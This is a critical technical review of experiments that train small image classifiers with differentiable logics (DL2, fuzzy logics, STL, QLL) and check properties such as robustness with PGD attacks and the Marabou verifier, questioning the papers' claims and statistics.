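The attack tests on the networks with 100 hidden units covered more training methods. Adversarial training protected better than the DL2 loss for standard robustness. These small networks were weaker with data augmentation than with plain training, although augmentation helped somewhat on an 18-layer network. Random sampling could not distinguish the methods, because satisfaction was 100% for standard robustness and above 98% for strong classification robustness.

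Adversarial training also reduced accuracy the most, from 88.2% to 85.1% on clothing and from 92.4% to 83.5% on signs. Every DL2 network's accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of plain training's. These figures are for the larger networks, and no accuracy was published for the networks that were verified. Casadio and colleagues also did not use Marabou to verify an adversarially trained network, so the method that did best under attack has no verification result. The 2025 MNIST experiment lacks the same comparison.

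In 2023, Ślusarz and colleagues presented a specification language that includes "for all" in the formula and lets a user swap one logic for another without rewriting the specification. They used it to compare how much each logic improved standard robustness, and to prove that several logics are sound, meaning that a formula with the value "fully true" really is true. In a 2024 preprint, Flinkow and colleagues list Łukasiewicz and Yager logic as not sound. The Łukasiewicz "or" adds its two values, so two half-true statements combine to 1, or "fully true". Soundness applies to the formula's value at a given input, so it doesn't rule out violations that the attack misses.

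### One traffic-sign rule in three experiments

Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan returned three times to a rule from the DL2 paper about groups of related classes. They sorted German traffic signs into six groups, such as speed limits and danger signs. For each group, the total probability must be either very low or very high:

$$\text{for all } x\in B_\varepsilon(\hat x)\text{ and every group }G:\quad \sum_{g\in G}f(x)_g\le\delta\ \text{ or }\ \sum_{g\in G}f(x)_g\ge 1-\delta$$

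In the 2024 and 2025 experiments, $\delta$ was 0.02. A network that satisfies the rule may confuse two speed limits but cannot be uncertain whether a sign is a speed limit or a stop sign. The rule joins several "or" statements with "and", so it tests how the logics combine statements.

Each cell below gives accuracy, then satisfaction, in percent. The papers call product logic "Reichenbach".

| Training | 2023 preview, data points only | 2024 preprint, $\varepsilon=0.6$ | 2025 article, $\varepsilon=16/255$ |
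|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.93 / 49.97 | 56.73 / 22.15 | 98.66 / 63.61 |
| DL2 | 88.16 / 77.25 | 31.92 / 84.12 | 98.27 / 88.61 |
| Gödel | 88.38 / 74.20 | 34.76 / 99.39 | 98.32 / 93.58 |
| Łukasiewicz | 85.26 / 78.43 | 34.13 / 74.54 | 98.05 / 94.21 |
| Product | 86.52 / 77.56 | 28.00 / 79.76 | 98.27 / 92.77 |
| Yager | 87.47 / 76.47 | 33.44 / 90.06 | 98.23 / 93.08 |

The 2023 preview trained networks on 90% of the data and gave 10% of the examples wrong labels, so that plain training would leave room for improvement. The researchers later judged this setup too weak, because a dataset may contain few examples that break a rule. From 2024, they used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for violations during training.

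In the 2024 figures, the network trained with Gödel logic misreads almost two signs in three, yet it easily beats plain training on accuracy multiplied by satisfaction, the measure Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan used to rank the logics. In *Towards Correct-by-Construction Machine-Learnt Models*, a summary for a doctoral symposium, they call Gödel logic the best performer and find this surprising because its "and" ignores every part except the worst.

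The network satisfied the rule on 99.39% of the test images and classified 34.76% correctly, so on at least 64% of them it satisfied the rule but gave the wrong label. This can happen because the rule does not mention the correct label. A network that classified every image as a stop sign with complete confidence would satisfy the rule on every input, and a verifier could prove that it did.

In the 2025 journal article, the loss of accuracy was only 0.3 to 0.6 points, compared with 22 or more the year before. The radius was about a tenth as large, but Flinkow and colleagues had also changed the network, so it is unclear which change reduced the loss. Łukasiewicz logic moved from last among the five logics to first. The four fuzzy logics finished within 1.5 points of one another, and the article reports one figure for each, with no spread over repeated runs. Flinkow and colleagues also used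 test-set results to choose the best of the last few training epochs, which makes all the figures slightly optimistic.

None of the three experiments used a verifier to check this rule. Marabou could not have checked the rule as written, because the group totals are sums of softmax probabilities.

### Rules that hold because they never apply

An "if A, then B" rule is true whenever A is false, so a network can satisfy it by making A false. In the journal article's CIFAR-10 example, at a radius of 24/255, if the probability of "cat" is at least 0.1, then "dog" must be at least as probable as "frog". Each of the other nine classes has a similar rule.

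Training with Łukasiewicz logic raised satisfaction measured by attack from 36.96% to 97.07%, but accuracy fell from 62.83% to 18.66%. Random guessing would score 10%. Flinkow and colleagues explain that the network learned to give "cat" a low probability even when the picture showed a cat. Four other fuzzy variants did worse, with accuracy below 17% and less satisfaction than plain training. DL2 raised satisfaction to 61.69% and accuracy slightly, to 65.54%.

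Accuracy does not always give such a warning. For a rule about even and odd digits on MNIST, four fuzzy variants exceeded 99.5% satisfaction and kept accuracy near 91%, about the same as plain training. The rule had two "if" conditions, one for even digits and one for odd. With those four variants, one condition was never true, so half of the rule held by default. On a balanced dataset, each condition should fail about half the time. With the Kleene-Dienes variant, the conditions failed 52% and 55% of the time, but satisfaction was only 77.59%, so a ranking by satisfaction alone would put it well below the four variants that satisfied half the rule by default.

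A verifier would not catch this either, since an implication whose condition never holds is still true. To interpret a proof of such a rule, readers also need to know how often the condition holds.

### Standard robustness on MNIST

Standard robustness, applied here to the class probabilities, has no "if" condition on the outputs that a network could avoid meeting. Flinkow and colleagues trained networks for it in the journal article and in their 2025 framework paper, which also covers a drone controller. Each table cell gives accuracy, then satisfaction measured by attack, both in percent.

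| Experiment | Plain | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework paper: MNIST, $\varepsilon=0.3$, $\delta=0.05$ | 99.30 / 0.49 | 96.96 / 92.38 | 86.27 / 92.18 |
| Journal article: MNIST, $\varepsilon=0.4$, $\delta=0.1$ | 99.17 / 0.02 | 92.97 / 80.82 | 91.02 / 93.47 |
| Journal article: Fashion-MNIST, $\varepsilon=0.2$, $\delta=0.1$ | 89.79 / 0.02 | 79.22 / 58.14 | 75.23 / 86.89 |

The gains in satisfaction over plain training are very large on both datasets, but the loss of accuracy varies. In the framework paper, where Flinkow and colleagues attacked each image with 20 PGD steps from 30 starting points, DL2 and fuzzy logic reached almost the same satisfaction, but DL2 raised the error rate from 0.7% to 3.0% and fuzzy logic raised it to 13.7%. In the journal article, fuzzy logic reached higher satisfaction than DL2 and lost only two to four points more accuracy.

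The shape of the losses may explain part of the journal result. Let $d$ be the largest movement of any class probability. Once $d$ exceeds $\delta$, the DL2 loss is $d-\delta$, with a constant slope of 1. The article's fuzzy loss is $(d-\delta)/(d+\delta)$, with slope $2\delta/(d+\delta)^2$. At $\delta=0.1$, that slope is about 0.17 for the largest violations and 5 for those just over the limit. The fuzzy loss therefore gives relatively more weight to near misses, the cases that decide whether an image counts as satisfied.

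All these percentages depend on how well the attack searches. In the 2024 preprint, a plainly trained MNIST network satisfied standard robustness for 32.37% of images at $\varepsilon=0.8$ and $\delta=0.01$. The property is harder to satisfy with a larger $\varepsilon$ and a smaller $\delta$, yet the plainly trained networks in the table satisfied easier versions for fewer than 0.5% of images. The networks differ, but the most likely explanation is that the 2024 attack missed most violations. By 2025, Flinkow and colleagues had switched to AutoPGD.

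The preprint reports 95.42% satisfaction with DL2 at the same settings and no loss of accuracy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this cannot be the true rate for a network that classifies confidently. At a radius of 0.8, the cubes around all the images again contain the same uniform grey picture. Where the property holds, the output for an image is within 0.01 of the output for the grey picture, so the outputs for any two such images are within 0.02 of each other. But a confident classifier gives "7" a probability near 1 for a picture of a 7 and near 0 for a picture of a 1. The property could therefore hold only around images of a single digit, which make up roughly a tenth of the test set.

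This argument does not apply to the experiments in the table, because their radii are below 0.5. Determining whether standard robustness holds in those experiments would require a verifier. Flinkow and colleagues write that their tools could not check standard robustness because it compares two runs of the network. For a fixed test image, however, the output of one run is a constant that can be computed in advance. Casadio and colleagues had already used Marabou to check standard robustness on networks without softmax.

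For the verification part of the journal article, Flinkow and colleagues instead used a much smaller network and required the true class's raw score to be at least 3. This was the 500-image Marabou experiment, and the article confirms that the images missing from its percentages were timeouts. Flinkow and colleagues suggest also requiring all the other classes to score below the threshold, to rule out networks that score every class above it. That would take ten queries per image instead of one, and the original run had already lasted almost 19 hours.

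## Seven logics compared by verified satisfaction: the 2026 study

The 2025 MNIST experiment ran Marabou on networks from only two logics, with one run of each and a property that contained no "and" or "or". In May 2026, Flinkow and colleagues published a broader comparison in the paper that introduces QLL. They trained networks with seven logics, using five random seeds, and verified the resulting networks. The logics were QLL, DL2, STL, and the Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager fuzzy logics. In the paper's results, QLL leads to substantially higher verified rates than every other logic on some constraints but not on others, which contradicts the paper's main claim that it does so on every constraint.

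### Networks, training and time limits

The study used small networks because complete verification slows down sharply as ReLUs are added. Each network had two convolutional layers, with 4 and 8 filters, followed by two fully connected layers. Only the first convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer had ReLUs.

Flinkow and colleagues trained every network for 100 passes through the data, with the same optimiser and the same rule for balancing the logic loss against the prediction loss. They tuned nothing for individual logics. This prevented them from favouring their own logic through tuning, but it also means the study can't show how well a logic that needs a different balance would have done with it. STL and QLL each have a setting ($\nu$ and $p$) for how closely their soft connectives follow the exact minimum and maximum. The researchers tried the values 1, 2, 5 and 10 on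 two properties and only 5 on the rest.

Marabou had a limit of 30 seconds per query. For the digit and clothing datasets, it checked a fixed random subset of the test images. Nearly all the published means are multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which is consistent with averaging five runs on a subset of 100 images. Even with so few images, verification took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training.

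### The properties

Two of the five properties are familiar. Classification robustness uses a radius of $\varepsilon=0.2$ on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The threshold property ("strong classification robustness") sets the minimum raw score for the true class at 0.7 on MNIST and 0.6 on Fashion-MNIST. Its radius is 0.1 on MNIST, but for Fashion-MNIST the paper gives 0.2 in its list of settings and 0.1 in its results.

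The third property, at $\varepsilon=0.1$, concerns groups of classes in Fashion-MNIST. If the picture shows clothing, the true class must score at least as high as sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. If it shows footwear, the true class must score at least as high as five kinds of clothing. The property still allows the network to confuse a shirt with a coat.

The last two properties use photographs of dice. Flinkow and colleagues rolled physical dice, took 340 pictures and labelled the three visible faces in each. They trained on 272 pictures and tested on 68. Opposite faces of a die are never visible together, so "not both" forbids the network to predict both faces of any opposite pair. "Exactly one" also requires it to predict one of the two:

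$$\bigwedge_{(i,j)}(\neg y_i\vee\neg y_j)\wedge(y_i\vee y_j)$$

Here $(i,j)$ runs over the three pairs of opposite faces, and $y_i$ means that the network predicts face $i$. Both dice properties use $\varepsilon=4/255$, or about 0.016.

### Verified rates

The table gives the percentage of images proved at the training radius, with the standard deviation over seeds. STL and QLL use a setting of 5, the only one tried on every property.

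| Property and dataset | Plain | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, MNIST | 2.0 ± 1.9 | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 93.4 ± 9.4 |
| Threshold, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 15.2 ± 9.3 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 99.0 ± 1.0 |
| Classification robustness, MNIST | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 |
| Classification robustness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 23.2 ± 9.6 |
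| Clothing/footwear, Fashion-MNIST | 19.0 ± 0.0 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 25.8 ± 11.9 | 87.2 ± 12.3 |
| Not both, dice | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 13.5 ± 16.2 | 73.5 ± 19.0 | 69.7 ± 17.4 |
| Exactly one, dice | 6.2 ± 6.2 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 14.7 ± 10.3 |

QLL has a higher mean than plain training in all seven rows. DL2 beats plain training in five, ties in one and loses in one. Its lead on "not both" is only one point, far smaller than the spread between seeds.

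QLL's advantage over STL is less general than the headline claim. QLL clearly beats STL on classification robustness and clothing/footwear. On the threshold property, the two tie exactly, including the standard deviations, because both logics translate its single comparison as $\delta-f(x)_c$ and the training is therefore the same. On "not both", STL is ahead at setting 5. When each logic uses its best setting, QLL leads by 82.9% to 82.4%, a difference of about one image in three runs.

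DL2's result on MNIST classification robustness comes almost entirely from one lucky run. With 100 images per run, a mean of 10.4% and a standard deviation of 21.6 points are possible only if one run had 49 proofs and the other four had 3 in total. For "exactly one", an average of only about 10 of 68 pictures were verified for QLL, 7 for STL, 4 for plain training and 2 for DL2. QLL's standard deviation is 7 pictures, so I would not rank the methods on this property.

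The next table gives accuracy and then the unknown rate, both in percent, for six of the pairings.

| Property and dataset | Plain | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, MNIST | 97.6 ± 0.4; 14.2 ± 18.1 | 97.6 ± 0.4; 29.2 ± 19.8 | 97.5 ± 0.3; 6.6 ± 9.4 | 97.5 ± 0.3; 6.6 ± 9.4 |
| Threshold, Fashion-MNIST | 87.4 ± 0.5; 0.6 ± 0.9 | 87.0 ± 0.5; 17.8 ± 6.1 | 86.7 ± 0.6; 1.0 ± 1.0 | 86.7 ± 0.6; 1.0 ± 1.0 |
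| Classification robustness, MNIST | 97.6 ± 0.4; 0.0 ± 0.0 | 97.1 ± 1.2; 26.4 ± 32.8 | 97.7 ± 0.5; 4.0 ± 6.2 | 96.1 ± 0.8; 30.0 ± 28.8 |
| Clothing/footwear, Fashion-MNIST | 87.4 ± 0.5; 1.8 ± 2.5 | 86.9 ± 0.8; 36.6 ± 11.8 | 87.2 ± 0.5; 35.0 ± 5.5 | 85.2 ± 1.7; 12.0 ± 11.7 |
| Not both, dice | 83.8 ± 4.7; 5.6 ± 2.4 | 83.7 ± 1.5; 4.4 ± 3.4 | 83.8 ± 2.8; 0.9 ± 1.3 | 82.9 ± 3.9; 2.4 ± 3.0 |
| Exactly one, dice | 83.8 ± 4.7; 5.6 ± 3.0 | 83.7 ± 2.1; 6.5 ± 6.7 | 82.9 ± 3.4; 4.4 ± 2.1 | 82.5 ± 4.4; 5.9 ± 5.4 |

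QLL's clear leads hold even if every unknown result for the competing logic is counted as a proof. On clothing/footwear, this would raise DL2's mean to 67.6%, still below the 87.2% that Marabou proved for QLL. On MNIST classification robustness, it would give DL2 36.8%, compared with QLL's 46.0%. On "exactly one", however, it would give STL 15.0%, slightly above QLL's 14.7%.

Accuracy fell slightly. QLL lost 1.5 points on MNIST classification robustness, raising the error rate by about 60% (from 2.4% to 3.9%), and 2.2 points on clothing/footwear. DL2 lost at most 0.5 points in the table. But on Fashion-MNIST classification robustness, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.0% with DL2 and to 84.6% with STL. Marabou did not prove the property for any image with either logic, and it left 12.0 ± 12.1% of images unknown for DL2 and 1.6 ± 1.7% for STL.

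### Easy proofs

Plain training scored 19.0 ± 0.0% on clothing/footwear, which is odd because five networks trained from different random seeds should not all get exactly the same score. The specification probably explains it. Fashion-MNIST has ten classes, but the property's two groups cover only eight. Trousers and bags belong to neither group, so the property holds for their images whatever the network does. About a fifth of the test images should come from these two classes. If the subset contained 19 of them, the verifier proved the property for those 19 and for none of the other 81.

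Without those 19, the rates become 0% for plain training, 15% for DL2, 8% for STL and 84% for QLL. QLL still leads, and DL2 and STL improve on a baseline of zero. This recount is inferred from the class lists and the zero spread.

A network can satisfy the threshold property through the shortcut described earlier, adding the same constant to all ten scores. STL and QLL reward this without limit, because their loss keeps falling as the true class's score rises and the cross-entropy does not change when all scores rise together. DL2 rewards it only until the attacked point reaches the threshold. The 93% and 99% in the table, with almost no loss of accuracy, are what one would expect if the networks had learned the shortcut, but they do not prove it. Checking the same networks for classification robustness would settle the question, but in the published comparison each network was verified only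 for the property it was trained on.

A network can satisfy "not both" trivially by predicting neither face of a pair. It could name the right faces on the clean photograph but predict neither when the pixels change, and its accuracy would not reveal this. "Exactly one" rules this out. With QLL at the setting 5, the verified rate is 69.7% for "not both" and 14.7% for "exactly one". The second property is harder in other ways too, but a drop this large suggests that many of the "not both" proofs relied on the network being allowed to predict neither face.

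### The fuzzy logics hardly changed anything

Flinkow and colleagues tested the four fuzzy logics on three of the seven pairings. Each cell gives accuracy, verified rate and unknown rate, in percent.

| Training | Not both, dice | Exactly one, dice | Classification robustness, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83.8 ± 4.7; 12.4 ± 12.1; 5.6 ± 2.4 | 83.8 ± 4.7; 6.2 ± 6.2; 5.6 ± 3.0 | 97.6 ± 0.4; 0.0 ± 0.0; 0.0 ± 0.0 |
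| Gödel | 83.8 ± 4.7; 12.4 ± 12.1; 5.6 ± 2.4 | 83.4 ± 1.6; 2.9 ± 4.2; 10.3 ± 2.1 | 97.5 ± 0.4; 0.0 ± 0.0; 0.4 ± 0.5 |
| Łukasiewicz | 83.8 ± 4.7; 12.4 ± 12.1; 5.6 ± 2.4 | 84.4 ± 3.2; 5.9 ± 6.2; 8.1 ± 3.1 | 97.6 ± 0.3; 0.0 ± 0.0; 0.2 ± 0.4 |
| Product | 83.6 ± 3.9; 12.9 ± 13.2; 4.4 ± 3.7 | 84.2 ± 1.9; 3.4 ± 3.4; 10.3 ± 2.9 | 97.6 ± 0.4; 0.0 ± 0.0; 0.5 ± 0.6 |
| Yager ($r=2$) | 82.9 ± 2.6; 11.8 ± 11.3; 6.2 ± 2.4 | 85.9 ± 2.1; 3.4 ± 3.1; 6.4 ± 0.8 | 97.5 ± 0.6; 0.0 ± 0.0; 0.2 ± 0.5 |

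On "not both", the Gödel and Łukasiewicz results all match those of plain training, at both the full radius and half of it. The most likely explanation is that these two losses had no effect on the weights, so Marabou verified the same networks three times.

Gödel logic's formula for "not" partly explains its result. It turns 0 into 1 and every other value into 0, so a small change in a score almost never changes the output, and the gradient is zero. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the paper prints the same rule for product logic's "not", yet product logic's figures differ slightly from plain training's. Łukasiewicz logic's "not" is $1-a$, which has a nonzero slope, but its "or" is flat, equalling 1 whenever the two faces' truth values add up to no more than 1.

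Some of the fuzzy-logic figures for "exactly one" also seem to rest on fewer than five runs. One figure is 3.4%, but five runs of 68 pictures give 340 results, and no whole number of proofs out of 340 rounds to 3.4%. Seven proofs out of 204 pictures does round to 3.4%, and 204 pictures would be three runs.

The fuzzy logic in the 2025 experiment did far better than plain training, so these results do not show that fuzzy logics are useless for verification. However, the 2025 evidence comes from a single comparison with a different loss, and the best result used a training radius twice the verified one.

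### At half the training radius

Flinkow and colleagues also verified every network at half its training radius, where some of the differences were much smaller. On clothing/footwear at radius 0.05, Marabou proved 54.0 ± 11.0% for plain training, 85.6 ± 6.7% for DL2, 99.8 ± 0.4% for QLL, and between 79% and 85% for STL, depending on the setting. On the threshold property, plain training reached 66.6 ± 7.5% on MNIST and 41.0 ± 15.0% on Fashion-MNIST, DL2 reached 95.6 ± 2.7% and 85.0 ± 7.0%, and STL and QLL reached 100% on both.

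So DL2's networks often satisfy the property close to the image but fail towards the edge of the cube. Someone who needs a guarantee at a given radius might do better to train with DL2 at twice that radius. The study did not test this at a matched verification radius, and the larger training radius might reduce accuracy.

For classification robustness on MNIST, by contrast, the verifier proved 88.2 ± 2.7% for QLL at half the radius and left only 0.8% unknown, so QLL's large spread at the full radius comes from the harder queries. It proved 38.6 ± 40.9% for DL2, which means some seeds worked and others failed almost completely. It proved 1.4 ± 2.6% for STL and still nothing for the fuzzy logics. On Fashion-MNIST, it proved 6.2 ± 13.3% for DL2 and 4.4 ± 8.2% for STL.

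On the dice, the methods ranked in roughly the same order as at the full radius. For "not both", STL's four settings ranged from 88.8% to 92.4% and QLL's from 88.8% to 93.8%, while DL2 had 44.4 ± 17.4% and plain training 40.9 ± 17.8%. For "exactly one", QLL had 42.4 ± 14.7%, STL 34.7 ± 16.6%, plain training 27.6 ± 14.5% and DL2 25.3 ± 11.5%.

### Does shadow-lifting explain the lead?

The paper offers several explanations for QLL's results, one based on the range of the loss and the others on the connectives. The range matters even for the threshold property, which has no connectives to compare.

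A connective is shadow-lifting if its value rises whenever any one of its parts rises. Varnai and Dimarogonas proposed this property as a remedy for the shadowing problem. Flinkow and colleagues classify DL2, STL, QLL and product logic as shadow-lifting, but not the other three fuzzy logics. They conclude that their experiments confirm the hypothesis, because the fuzzy logics did worse.

I don't think the experiments confirm that shadow-lifting helps. Product logic and DL2 are both shadow-lifting, but product logic did no better than the other fuzzy logics, and DL2 did about as well on the dice properties as training without a logic. Something else could have blocked the training signal in both cases, since DL2's comparisons and the fuzzy implications give no gradient once they hold. But then the comparison between the groups doesn't isolate the effect of shadow-lifting either.

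STL's place on the list is also doubtful. The paper defines shadow-lifting as "entry-wise strictly increasing", but STL's conjunction can fall when one of its inputs rises. With $\nu=1$ and two comparisons that hold by 0.5 and 1, the formula gives 0.63. If the second holds by 2 instead, the result should rise, but it falls to 0.57. The gradient on a comparison that already holds comfortably can therefore have the wrong sign. Flinkow and colleagues do notice that STL's gradients differ in size and direction from those of an exact maximum, and they say this is why STL lags behind QLL.

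QLL itself provides a better test. The derivative of its conjunction with respect to one part is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,\frac1p\log(e^{px}+e^{py})=\frac{e^{px}}{e^{px}+e^{py}}$$

so the parts share the training signal in proportion to $e^{px}$. Suppose one comparison is exactly balanced and another holds by 1. At $p=1$ the second gets 27% of the signal, at $p=5$ it gets 0.7%, and at $p=10$ about 0.005%. QLL is shadow-lifting at every finite $p$, but at 10 the effect is negligible unless the scores are very close. If shadow-lifting produced the lead, then most of the lead should disappear as $p$ grows.

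The next table shows how the verified rates changed with the setting, with the unknown rates in brackets.

| Setting ($\nu$ or $p$) | STL, clothing/footwear | QLL, clothing/footwear | STL, not both | QLL, not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4 ± 16.0 (34.4 ± 10.5) | 97.4 ± 2.5 (2.0 ± 2.4) | 82.4 ± 18.9 (0.3 ± 0.7) | 77.9 ± 3.9 (1.5 ± 1.5) |
| 2 | 27.2 ± 15.0 (35.4 ± 10.7) | 90.4 ± 12.6 (8.2 ± 11.7) | 73.8 ± 16.8 (4.4 ± 6.1) | 82.9 ± 7.2 (1.2 ± 0.7) |
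| 5 | 25.8 ± 11.9 (35.0 ± 5.5) | 87.2 ± 12.3 (12.0 ± 11.7) | 73.5 ± 19.0 (0.9 ± 1.3) | 69.7 ± 17.4 (2.4 ± 3.0) |
| 10 | 26.6 ± 11.7 (34.8 ± 7.2) | 88.0 ± 11.4 (10.4 ± 9.8) | 71.5 ± 19.4 (2.1 ± 2.5) | 72.1 ± 11.9 (2.6 ± 2.6) |

On clothing/footwear, training with QLL at $p=10$ still gives verified satisfaction on 88% of images. Sharing the signal may explain the extra nine points at $p=1$, but it can hardly explain QLL's sixty-point lead over STL.

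The same table is evidence against a related explanation, that soft connectives help because they approach the exact minimum and maximum. A larger setting brings the connective closer to the exact one, but the verified rates do not rise with it in any column and mostly fall slightly. Gödel logic, which uses the exact minimum and maximum, gained nothing. Flinkow and colleagues concede that their experiments cannot separate the effect of this closeness from the effect of the range.

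The study does not test an unbounded logic with a hard maximum, which is QLL at $p=\infty$. If that logic did as well as QLL at $p=10$, neither softness nor shadow-lifting would be needed.

### A built-in margin

The formula suggests another possibility, which is an inference and not something that the study tested. QLL's "and" over $n$ comparisons is never smaller than the worst violation and can exceed it by up to $(\log n)/p$:

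$$\max_i v_i\;\le\;\frac1p\log\sum_{i=1}^n e^{p v_i}\;\le\;\max_i v_i+\frac{\log n}{p}$$

Here $v_i$ is the violation of comparison $i$, negative if the comparison holds. Suppose a sneaker's true class outscores each of the five clothing classes by the same amount. The loss does not reach zero until that amount is $\log 5\approx1.6$ at $p=1$, but 0.16 is enough at $p=10$. A logic loss that is pessimistic in this way requires a margin, and a margin at the attacked points leaves some slack for points the attack missed.

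STL's "and" errs in the other direction. When the property holds, the "and" returns a weighted average of the margins, which is never below the smallest margin. When the property fails, it returns a violation no larger than the true one.

This fits the pattern of QLL's wins fairly well. The classification robustness and clothing/footwear properties use only "and", for which QLL is pessimistic and STL optimistic, and QLL wins clearly on both. The "not both" property joins three "or" statements with "and". QLL's "or" understates violations, which counteracts the margin, and QLL loses its advantage on this property. The best clothing/footwear result also came at $p=1$, where the margin is largest.

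However, the margin can only matter through how the gradient is shared among comparisons, because training does not stop when the loss reaches zero and adding a constant to a loss does not change its gradient. At small $p$, comparisons that barely hold still receive some of the gradient. The margin explanation therefore partly restates shadow-lifting, and the result at $p=10$ limits how much either can explain. A direct test would add an explicit margin to the specification, such as "the true class must win by at least 1", and train STL and DL2 on that.

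Theory has not settled which logic is best for training. In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026), Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, to examine which properties each logic has. They supplied missing parts of earlier proofs about shadow-lifting. They also argue that empirical comparisons cannot give a clear, principled answer to the question of which logic suits training. That seems too pessimistic to me, because an experiment that changed one factor at a time could answer much of it.

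In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) prove that a specification's degree of validity in their system equals $e^{-\text{loss}}$, where the loss is the QLL loss. DL2's older guarantee is only that the formula is true when the loss is exactly zero. The new theorem gives meaning to every value of the loss, but it covers only formulas without "for all". It does not establish how far a low loss at the attacked points constrains the rest of the cube, so it cannot be used to predict a verified rate.

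### An earlier result with dice

*Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics*, a poster by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, reports a more striking result for "not both". They trained dice networks at $\varepsilon=16/255$, four times the radius of the 2026 study, and tested them on 69 pictures. They compared plain training, DL2, Gödel logic, a fuzzy logic labelled "Reichenbach" and an early smooth logic of their own.

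| Training | Accuracy | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.3% | 0 of 66 |
| DL2 | 91.3% | 0 of 49 |
| Gödel | 91.3% | 0 of 65 |
| Reichenbach | 92.8% | 0 of 65 |
| Early smooth logic | 91.3% | 66 of 66 |

The early logic resembles QLL. It replaces the minimum and maximum with smooth approximations, and one of the two versions on the poster uses the same log-sum-exp formula as QLL. Unlike QLL, it uses softplus for comparisons, a smooth version of ReLU that gradually flattens towards zero but never reaches it. Once a comparison holds, the training signal therefore weakens instead of vanishing as it does in DL2.

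With the smooth logic, all 66 pictures that had a verification result passed, and accuracy did not fall. Three more pictures are missing from the total. If they timed out, the true pass rate is between 95.7% and 100%. Twenty are missing for DL2, so its true rate could be as high as 29%, which is still far below the smooth logic's.

In the 2026 study, by contrast, QLL averaged between 69.7% and 82.9% on the same property with training and verification at 4/255, even though the smaller radius should be easier. The poster does not give the radius that Marabou checked. If it was smaller than 16/255, the poster's networks had the same advantage as those verified at half their training radius. The networks or their training also differed, since plain training reached 91.3% accuracy on the poster and 83.8% in the study. The poster used fixed weights for the two losses, while the study rescaled the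 logic loss during training.

Luck may also have played a part. The poster reports only one figure per method, and a single good run could look much better than the average. In the 2026 study, QLL's standard deviation on this property was between 4 and 17 points over five seeds. A perfect score on one small test set is good evidence that a smooth logic can work here, but the five-seed averages are a better measure of how often it does.

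### The missing control

The study's baseline is plain training, without any attack, so the networks trained with a logic loss had the advantage of both a formula to satisfy and difficult inputs from the attack. Measuring what the formula adds would require networks trained on the same inputs with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Flinkow and colleagues did not include any, and neither did the earlier verification experiments.

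For classification robustness, the QLL networks are close to that control. At $p=1$ their logic loss is the cross-entropy at the attacked input, and the study's $p=5$ only changes the scaling. The 46.0% on MNIST and 23.2% on Fashion-MNIST can therefore be read as results for a slightly altered form of adversarial training. On that reading, an old method beat DL2, STL and the fuzzy logics, and the two rows with the starkest contrast give little evidence about whether a new logic was necessary. Running $p=1$ would have provided the exact control, but the researchers used that setting only for clothing/footwear and "not both", not for classification robustness.

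A logic loss is more likely to be useful for the clothing/footwear property. The QLL loss compares the true class only with classes in the opposite group, so it does not train the network to separate shirts from coats. Adversarial training would still be a strong baseline, because a network that scores the correct class highest throughout the cube also satisfies the clothing/footwear property there. Every image with proven classification robustness would therefore also count as verified for this property. It is unclear from the published figures whether QLL's 87% to 97% is better than what adversarial training would achieve at the same radius.

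"Exactly one" is harder to reduce to a standard loss because it contains "or" statements. It is the most interesting test of the idea that logic can express things ordinary losses cannot, and every method did badly on it.

These results come from researchers testing a logic they designed, on networks they describe as purely demonstrative. Flinkow lists the paper as a preprint on his web page. Capucci and colleagues call its results very encouraging, but two of them co-wrote the study, so this is not independent confirmation. The code and data are public, and another group could add the control without designing anything new.

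## Why passing an attack often does not mean passing the verifier

Flinkow and colleagues also tested the 2026 networks without a verifier. They checked random points in each cube, then ran two attacks on every network trained with a logic loss. One attack maximised the loss from the logic used to train that network. The other maximised the QLL loss, so that all the networks were subject to the same attack.

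On MNIST classification robustness, networks trained with Gödel logic do better than those trained with QLL under the first of two attacks, but worse under the second attack and under verification. The Gödel networks classify 97.5% of the unperturbed test images correctly and give the right class the highest score at 95.3% of random points. An attack that uses Gödel logic's own loss finds no violation for 94.7% of images. The QLL attack fails to find a violation for only 0.3%, and Marabou proves the property for none. The QLL networks classify 96.1% of the unperturbed images correctly and give the right class the highest score at 95.9% of random points. Two runs of the QLL attack find no violation for 67.7% and 67.8% of images, and Marabou proves the property for 46.0%.

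### Where the lost images go

The gap between a network's score under its own attack and its verified rate has up to three parts. If the QLL attack finds violations that the network's own attack missed, that part of the gap comes from a weak attack. Unknown results account for another part. The remainder is what Marabou refuted beyond the share that the QLL attack had already broken:

$$\text{own attack}-\text{proved}=(\text{own attack}-\text{QLL attack})+\text{unknown}+\text{remainder}$$

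The first four numeric columns below are published means over five runs, in percent. The last three break the gap into parts, in percentage points. STL and QLL use a setting of 5.

| Property and logic | Random points | Own attack | QLL attack | Proved | Weak attack | Unknown | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, MNIST: DL2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 24.2 | 37.3 | 29.2 | 9.3 |
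| Threshold, MNIST: QLL | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.4 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Classification, MNIST: Gödel | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 94.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Classification, MNIST: DL2 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 47.3 | 26.4 | −13.7 |
| Classification, MNIST: STL | 85.0 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 60.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
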